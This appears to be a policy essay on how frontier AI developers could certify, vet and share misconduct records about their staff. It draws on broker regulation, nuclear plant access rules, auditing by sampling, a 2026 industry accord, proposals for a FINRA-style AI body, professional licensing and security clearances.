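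Employers responded to misconduct. Almost half of the advisers who committed it had lost or left their jobs by the following year, compared with about 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found another job in the industry within a year. On these figures, about 72 of every 100 offenders would still be working as advisers, about 50 at the same firm and 22 at a new one.

The firms that hired them tended to pay less and to employ more people who already had misconduct records. They were also less likely to dismiss someone for new misconduct, so an adviser who expected to break the rules again had a reason to go there. At Oppenheimer & Co. more than one adviser in seven had a record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms can employ such advisers because their customers don't know that the records exist or can't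 interpret them. Misconduct was more common at firms serving ordinary investors, and in counties with more elderly and less educated people, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The study is strong evidence that a public record does not by itself keep offenders out of an industry. It can't show how many more offenders would have found new jobs if there had been no public record, because every adviser in the data had one. Public records may have helped, since advisers with misconduct spent longer out of work and were more likely to leave the industry.

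The record is also incomplete, because brokers can have customer complaints erased through expungement, which requires the support of arbitrators and confirmation by a court. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found in *Deleting Misconduct* (2021) that brokers who had succeeded in erasing a complaint were about three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. Many of the erased complaints had evidently contained useful information. Because they are missing from BrokerCheck, the 7% figure may also be too low.

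FINRA has since tightened its rules. Since October 2023, a broker who files a separate case to have a complaint erased has needed the unanimous agreement of three specially trained arbitrators. The rules also set time limits and give state regulators a chance to take part. Another rule, in effect since 2022, addresses the finding about lax employers more directly than a better website would. It lets FINRA require a firm with an unusually large number of past offenders to set money aside.

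### Quiet resignations and the fear of a lawsuit

A company that suspects an employee of misconduct often finds it easier to let her resign and say nothing than to investigate. She keeps her reputation, her manager avoids questions about his supervision, and the company avoids a dispute. Only the next employer and the public lose, and neither takes part in the decision.

Suppose that finishing the investigation and defending a frank reference would cost the example developer $150,000. Suppose also that, without the reference, another developer would hire the engineer, who would then have a 5% chance of causing $20 million of harm. A quiet resignation would save the first developer $150,000 and cost everyone else $1 million on average. If a regulator discovered one in ten such cases, the fine would have to exceed $1.5 million to make the frank reference cheaper.

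The British rules are meant to block this route by forbidding firms to sign agreements that limit what they disclose in a reference. The American form shows that a resignation was forced, if the firm fills it in honestly. An AI developer could adopt the simpler rule of finishing any investigation it opens into a certified person, even if she leaves. Managers would then have much less to gain from pressing her to leave quickly.

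When employers say little about a former employee, it is usually because they fear a defamation claim. Truth is a defence, but proving it can be expensive, and a company that confirms only dates of employment runs almost no risk. In Britain, an employer may also have to compensate a former employee for a carelessly inaccurate reference, as the House of Lords held in *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), a case about an insurance salesman.

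In 2007, New York's highest court gave firms complete immunity from defamation claims over what they write on Form U5, while courts in many other states protect only firms that act in good faith. Complete immunity encourages frankness but leaves a broker with little remedy against a malicious employer. Because retaliation against AI staff is a serious worry, the law should probably protect a company only if it made reasonable enquiries and considered the person's reply.

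### A record that AI developers could share

Because there are only a few frontier developers, a shared record of misconduct would be easy to build but unusually risky for the people listed in it. While a broker with an unfair entry can still apply to thousands of firms, an engineer who trains the largest models may have only four or five possible employers, and one false entry could end her career in that work.

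Even with so few developers, one of them might still hire an offender. If each of four other developers had an independent 20% chance of hiring someone despite a bad reference, the chance that at least one would do so would be 59%. A developer that is short of skilled people and behind its competitors has an obvious reason to hire such a person. If developers share a record, the hiring company should therefore also have to write down why it considered the person fit, so that an inspector could read its reasons later.

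The record should cover only certified roles and state only what the company found, what it decided, when, and whether the employee appealed. It should exclude opinions such as "not a team player". It should also exclude restrictions that the company imposed because of the employee's nationality or a threat to their family, since neither is misconduct. Safety reports, lawsuits and trade union activity should never appear, and entries should expire after six years unless the misconduct was very serious.

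She should see an entry before any other company does and be able to attach her own account. If she disputes the facts, someone outside the company that wrote the entry must be able to correct it. Suppose five companies the size of the example developer each make entries on 2% of their 400 certified staff every year. After six years, the record would hold 240 entries. If one in ten were wrong, 24 people would be looking for work with a false accusation against them.

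Unlike BrokerCheck, this record should not be public. Brokers' public records can help customers choose an adviser, but the public does not choose which engineers train a model. A public list would also help foreign intelligence services find engineers who had lost their jobs and might hold a grudge. A prospective employer should be able to see a person's entry only after making them a conditional offer, and the person should be notified each time anyone views it.

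British construction companies have shown what can happen without such limits. In 2009 the country's data protection regulator raided the Consulting Association, which kept secret files on more than 3,000 workers and checked job applicants against them for over 40 companies. Some of the files concerned workers who had complained about safety on building sites. The workers did not know the entries existed, so they could not correct them.

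Competition law is another reason for care. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued six technology companies, including Google and Apple, over agreements not to recruit one another's staff, and the companies settled. Sharing facts about misconduct under a public rule would be different, but an agreement among AI developers not to hire anyone on the misconduct record would look much the same to an engineer who could no longer find work. Each company should therefore make its own hiring decisions, and the developers should not run the record themselves.

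## Checking the certifier, or moving the decision outside the firm

When a firm runs its own certification, it decides whether an engineer is fit and also writes the record that follows her to her next job. There are five main ways for someone outside the firm to check these decisions afterwards or make them instead.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who pays | Who holds the evidence | Who can punish |
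|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm under inspection | The employer | The employer, plus fees or taxes for the inspectors | The employer, but inspectors may read it | A regulator, which can fine the employer |
| Firm with an outside auditor | The employer | The employer | The employer, which shows the auditor what the contract requires | Nobody, unless a law or contract adds a penalty |
| Industry body | The body, or the employer under the body's rules | The developers, through a levy | Both | The body, under a government agency's supervision |
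| Professional licence | A licensing board | The engineer or her employer | The board has exam results and complaints; the employer has the work records | The board, which can suspend the engineer but not her employer |
| Government clearance | A government agency | Mostly taxpayers | The government | The government, which can end access and prosecute lies |

A careless employer can ignore even an excellent audit report if nobody has the power to act on it. A licensing board can discipline an engineer but not the executive who told her to hurry.

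### Nuclear plants, where the employer decides under inspection

American nuclear power plants already use something close to staff certification under inspection. The company that operates a plant decides who may enter its protected areas without an escort, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes the rules. The main rule, section 73.56 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the company to establish that each person given this access is trustworthy and reliable.

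Suppose a welder wants to work at a plant during a refuelling shutdown. With her written consent, the operator verifies her identity and recent jobs, reads her credit history, asks people who know her about her character, and sends her fingerprints to the FBI for a criminal-record check. She also takes psychological, drug and alcohol tests. One official at the plant then reads the results and decides whether she can work there.

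The checks continue after she starts. Her colleagues learn to recognise worrying behaviour and must report it, and she must report it if she is arrested. Her supervisor reviews her every year. The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three years for people in the most sensitive jobs. Each year it also carries out at least one random drug and alcohol test for every two workers with access.

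Plants hire many of the same contractors, so the operators share records of who has applied for access and what each plant decided. If one operator learns something that casts doubt on the welder, it must, on the same day, tell any other plant where she currently has access. This is quicker than revising a British reference.

If a nuclear plant operator refuses a worker access, it must give her the grounds, let her add information, and offer an impartial review. The reviewers may be the operator's own managers, provided they were not involved in the original decision. In a 2012 dispute between the operator Exelon and a union, a federal appeals court held that the NRC's rules did not prevent an outside arbitrator from reviewing refusals under a labour agreement. Few AI engineers have a union to negotiate such an agreement, so an AI rule would have to give them outside review directly. A nuclear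 worker who believes she lost access for raising a safety concern can also complain to the Department of Labor.

The operator must have the whole programme audited about every two years by people independent of those who run it. NRC inspectors also check the programme themselves. The agency can fine the operator, and it can bar people from nuclear work, whoever employs them, if they deliberately break the rules.

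Industry fees fund most of the NRC's budget. An operator cannot switch to a more lenient inspector, as the plants in Gujarat could with their auditors, so this is less of a conflict than it sounds. But an agency that depends on an industry for its income may still worry about that industry shrinking.

The checks can miss people. In 2010 Yemen arrested an American suspected of belonging to al-Qaeda who had passed screening to work as a labourer at several nuclear plants in the United States. Officials reported no sign that he had done anything wrong there. He may have had no dangerous connections when he was screened, in which case the screening was correct, but nobody can tell from the outcome.

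A regulator could copy most of these rules for AI. The NRC's power over the companies would be harder to copy, because a nuclear operator needs a licence to run its reactor, while an American developer needs none to train a model. The agency with the most relevant expertise, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is also unsettled. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its director resigned in July 2026 after about three months.

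### What an inspector can learn from a sample of files

An inspector could not reread every file at a large developer, so she would take a sample. Suppose that a careful assessor would have refused 20 of the example developer's 400 certificates, and that the inspector reads 30 files at random. The chance that the first file is sound is 380 in 400. If it is, the chance that the second is also sound is 379 in 399, and so on. Multiplying the 30 fractions gives about a 20% chance that she finds none of the 20 bad certificates, and so about an 80% chance that she finds at least one.

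If only four certificates are wrong, her chance falls to about 27%. The table shows how many files she would have to read to raise it.

| Files read | Chance of finding at least one, if 4 are wrong | Chance of finding at least one, if 20 are wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 27% | 80% |
| 60 | 48% | 96% |
| 132 | 80% | Over 99% |

A sample of 30 is therefore likely to expose a company that certifies carelessly, but it may well miss a few bad decisions at a company that is mostly careful. A clean result also doesn't rule out dozens of wrong certificates. If 37 were wrong, or about 9% of the total, she would still have nearly a 5% chance of drawing 30 good ones.

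These figures assume that she recognises every wrong certificate she reads. If she recognises only half of them, because the manager left out the awkward facts, her chance of finding at least one of the 20 drops from 80% to about 54%. She should therefore check some files against system logs and talk to the engineer's colleagues, even if that means reading fewer files.

She can improve her chances by choosing which files to read. At the example developer, 70 people can move model weights, approve tests and releases, or overrule a control. If all four wrong certificates belonged to people in this group and she drew her 30 files from it, her chance of finding at least one would rise from 27% to 90%. She should still read a few files from outside the group, because otherwise managers would soon learn which files nobody checks.

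Counting refusals would take much less work, but the count would be as hard to interpret as it is for British banks. Suppose that two companies each have 400 certified staff, that 12 people at each have fallen below the standard, and that each company refuses two certificates. Both would report a refusal rate of 0.5%, even if one was careful and the other careless. At the careful company, the other ten people moved to different work or resigned after their managers raised the problem. At the careless one, managers refused the two people whose failings everyone knew about and signed for the other ten.

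A high rate is no easier to interpret, because it could reflect strict assessment, poor hiring or a campaign against critics. To tell these apart, the inspector would need to know what happened to everyone who left a certified role before renewal, and how many people received restricted certificates. She could also remove the names from 20 old files, give them to assessors at another company, and see how often they reached the same decision.

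### Outside auditors and the White House accord

A company could hire an auditor to do this sampling without waiting for a regulator. Six American companies have already promised to hire outside auditors, though for a different purpose. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company agreed to put controls on its models, have an internal team check that they work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to recheck them, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

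All four commitments concern models. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) has the auditor assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", but not whether the people running those controls are honest or competent. An auditor might reasonably examine this anyway, because a control can fail if the engineer in charge does not understand it, but the company could reply that this was outside the contract.

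The accord also leaves each company to choose its own auditor. It appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting with officials on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by that date.

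Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies will coordinate this work through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and that standards for the audits have yet to be developed. The companies could still include staff in the audits. For example, the standards could let the auditor choose 30 certificates, read the files behind them, and tell the board committee how many were wrong. If each file took three hours, the audit would take 90 hours, which is very little for any of these companies.

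Nobody could force a company to act on the result. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that Trump called it "morally binding". Existing law might help a little. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and it might open a similar inquiry into a developer that advertised a certification scheme it did not really run. But the risk of an inquiry, like California's SB 53, gives a cautious company a reason to promise nothing about its staff.

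Under a draft bill from Anthropic, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, examine developers and their models periodically, and report certain imminent dangers to the department within 72 hours, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

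That condition is sensible, but an evaluator whom the developer could replace would still have a reason to please it, as the auditors in Gujarat did. A public body would have to assign the evaluator, or at least prevent the developer from replacing one who had reported a problem.

### An industry body modelled on FINRA

An industry body could assign auditors, write one standard for every developer, and punish developers that ignored it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. Industry would provide most of the money, the government would supervise, and the board would include independent technical experts. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review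 up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States.

Hassabis includes "vetting key personnel" in his list of good practices, along with strong cybersecurity and publishing technical details of models. Developers would only "be encouraged" to adopt these practices, whereas the model tests could become compulsory. He does not say who the key personnel are or what the vetting should cover.

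FINRA itself requires brokers to pass its exams and can bar them from the industry. The proposal adopts FINRA's funding model and relationship with government but leaves out this control over who may do the work, which is the part most relevant to staff certification.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes that each developer designate safety officers, and that those who sign off on the required model tests might need a licence from the industry body. The licence would make officers personally accountable for what they sign, and they could keep it if they changed employers. The officers would also form a cross-company committee that could report new dangers directly to the industry body's board.

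At the example developer, licensing by an outside body would probably cover some of the 30 people who approve tests and releases or can overrule a control. It would be considerably better than certification by the employer, because a company that wanted a more compliant officer could dismiss her but could not declare her unfit, and her replacement would need a licence from the same body. The company would still pay her, as Boeing paid its representatives, so a licence alone would not make her independent.

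Thomas's licence would not cover the engineers who handle model weights. His examiners would audit a developer's practices, from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. They could also look at how the developer vets these engineers, but Thomas does not list this among their tasks.

The main objection is capture, meaning that the body would come to serve the companies it regulates. Kahn collects complaints about FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

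The most specific complaint concerns the rule that lets FINRA restrict firms with unusually many past offenders. According to SLCG Economic Consulting, FINRA restricted no firms in the first year after it gained this power, although public evidence justified restricting at least 13. SLCG advises firms involved in securities litigation, so it is not neutral, and one year may be too short to judge a new power. But a body that hesitates to restrict a small brokerage might hesitate longer to tell one of its four or five largest members that a chief scientist is unfit.

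Thomas designs the board to prevent capture. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, compared with 12 to 10 at FINRA. Developers would elect their representatives jointly, so that no company owned a seat. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups. The supervising agency could impose its own rule if the body failed to write an adequate one. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, making it less dependent on any one developer.

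Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, doubt that the composition of a board is enough. They warn of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually moves away from the public's priorities. They compare developers that pay their own evaluators with the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 crisis. They propose separating the work, with the writing of safety standards funded only from outside the industry, shared testing tools paid for by developers, and evaluations done by public-interest institutions.

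For staff certification, the separation seems more useful than another independent seat on the board. The standard of fitness is a short document that a charity or a government could easily fund, and a developer could do a lot of damage by weakening one clause. Reading the files costs much more, and industry funding for that is acceptable if the developer cannot choose who reads them. The Gujarat experiment gives this some support.

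### Where the plan for an AI FINRA stands

The idea advanced quickly in the summer of 2026 and then lost momentum. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). Three days after his essay, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar regulator (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, which would put the regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

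Officials then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September the White House instead signed the accord, which creates no new body. By December officials were setting dates for carrying it out. A government task force announced on 4 October is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

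Congress may prefer a different design. Democrats won both houses in November (Lau et al.) and will take control in January. Senator Maria Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the standards agency NIST to write the safety rules and independent auditors to check compliance, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. A coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) also asks the government to set binding standards, because companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety."

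Thomas suggests that the president could start without a new statute by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The agreement would protect them from antitrust claims while they set up an early version of the body. The government could then buy AI only from companies that met the body's standards. The same protection might let developers share records of misconduct with less legal risk, but a voluntary body could not compel a developer to join or to report an embarrassing case.

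### A licence that belongs to the engineer

A professional licence would give an engineer some power against her employer. In *Setting a Higher Bar*, Sharma (2023) argues that people who build AI should need one, as doctors do. A board of AI engineers would set the entry requirements, write codes of conduct and practice guidelines, and suspend people who broke them. Courts could hold an engineer liable for malpractice if her work fell below her profession's standard and harmed someone as a result.

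An engineer who breaks the rules for her employer would then risk her career, not just her job. If a vice-president tells her to skip a required test, she can reply that she would lose her licence and that the company might be liable for making her do it. Sharma compares her to a surgeon, whose hospital may want to cut costs but cannot order malpractice.

The argument is stronger when everyone who could replace her needs the same licence. Suppose that without licences, each of five qualified engineers has a 30% chance of refusing to skip the test. If they decide independently, the vice-president has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one who will do it. If the threat of losing a licence raises each engineer's chance of refusing to 95%, his chance falls to about 23%. These numbers are invented, but in general a rule that binds a whole profession makes it harder for a manager to get around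 a refusal by asking someone else.

Critics reply that AI engineering has no settled standard of practice to enforce. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, made the same objection to licensing software engineers in 1999, calling licensing premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. American licensing boards later offered a software engineering exam anyway, but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it in six years. Turnout was low partly because hardly any software job required the licence, so it does not show that a compulsory licence would fail.

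Sharma answers that professions begin with crude rules against the worst practices and refine them later. Medicine also involves judgement and bad luck, yet doctors have enforceable standards. She thinks AI already has enough good practices to start with, such as knowing the statistics behind a model and having people attack it to find its weaknesses.

Her answer works for only some duties. A board could now enforce a rule against switching off the logs during a training run, because everyone can tell whether an engineer has broken it. It would struggle to decide whether an engineer had done enough to test a model's ability to deceive people. Nguyen and colleagues wrote in 2026, nearly three years after Sharma's article, that there is still "no settled science of frontier assessment". On such questions a board would probably follow the practice of the largest developers, since most of the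 experts work there.

A licence would also do little about theft. An exam cannot predict that someone will copy files three years later, and a licensing board that meets every few weeks to hear complaints cannot suspend a person's access within minutes. Punishment would also be slow, since a disciplinary case in an established profession can take years, and the engineer may keep working in the meantime unless the board orders an interim suspension.

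The nuclear industry offers a narrower model. People who operate a reactor's controls need an individual licence from the NRC as well as their employer's permission to enter the plant. The licence requires exams and medical checks, lasts six years, and covers a particular plant. But it ends when the operator leaves the company or the company decides she no longer needs it, so it protects her less from her employer than Sharma wants. An AI licence would have to remain valid after dismissal to be useful to an engineer who refused an order.

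### Government clearance

Government investigators can search intelligence records that no employer or licensing board can see. Searching them for the 40 people at the example developer who can move model weights might reveal a connection to a foreign intelligence service that a private interview would miss. The government also has no product to launch, so it would not approve someone just to meet a release date.

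But it might refuse people for reasons unrelated to their fitness. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced Colin Burns, its original choice to lead CAISI, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Governments have wide discretion over political appointments like that one, but an administration that distrusts a company's former staff could also be slow to clear its current staff.

Clearances have become political. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had rejected claims that the 2020 election was rigged. The same order suspended clearances held by people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked, pending a review. If AI engineers needed clearances, a president could stop a developer's most sensitive work by suspending its staff's clearances, without accusing any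 of them of wrongdoing.

The courts would offer limited help to an engineer refused by a government agency. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the merits of a clearance denial, and courts have since generally been reluctant to question such denials. They may still hear a claim that the government broke its own procedures or violated someone's constitutional rights. An engineer refused by her employer has more obvious remedies than one refused by an agency that will not reveal its evidence.

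Delay is another problem. In 2024 and 2025, contractors commonly waited around eight months for a top-secret clearance. If ten of the 40 custodians left each year and each replacement waited eight months, an average of six or seven posts would have nobody in them who could do the full job. The company would have to leave the work undone, overload the remaining custodians, or grant provisional access, which would defeat part of the purpose.

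Requiring a security clearance would also exclude many of the industry's researchers, because foreign nationals generally cannot get one, as Thomas points out in connection with sensitive model tests. And the government would hold a file on the debts, relatives and past mistakes of everyone who could move a frontier model. Those files would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service trying to recruit an AI engineer, and they could be stolen. In 2015 it emerged that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. An industry body with a central archive would face the same danger.

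Airports use a compromise that avoids some of these problems. The Transportation Security Administration checks workers against security databases, and workers also undergo a criminal-record check, but the airport issues the badge and controls where each person may go. An AI developer could similarly send the government the names of its weight custodians and get an answer within a fixed time. The government would report specific concerns to a few cleared people at the company, and the company would decide on access. If officials wanted to block someone outright, they should have to give their reasons to an independent tribunal, in secret if necessary.

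### Which arrangement suits loyalty, and which suits conduct

It is probably best for the employer to decide on loyalty, using information from the government and subject to inspection. The company wants to keep its secrets and can cut off access immediately. It mainly lacks intelligence about foreign recruitment, which the government can supply without running the whole process. The inspector would check that the company had made its enquiries and acted on the answers, as the NRC does at nuclear plants. This arrangement is worth applying to the 40 weight custodians first. A government check on all 400 certified staff would cause far more delay and create a much larger set of records that could be stolen.

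The employer should have less control over certifying conduct, because an honest report of a failed test may cost it money. An industry body with an independent majority could license the people who approve tests and releases, and assign auditors to read a sample of everyone else's files. It should start with duties that an outsider can verify, such as keeping the logs on and reporting a failed test, and leave finer judgements about test quality until experts agree on how to make them. Similarly, for models, Nguyen and colleagues would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring before relying on a single test result.

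Neither arrangement exists for AI in the United States yet. The companies that signed the accord could begin the work on conduct soonest, by including staff files in what the auditors they have agreed to hire by 31 December will review.
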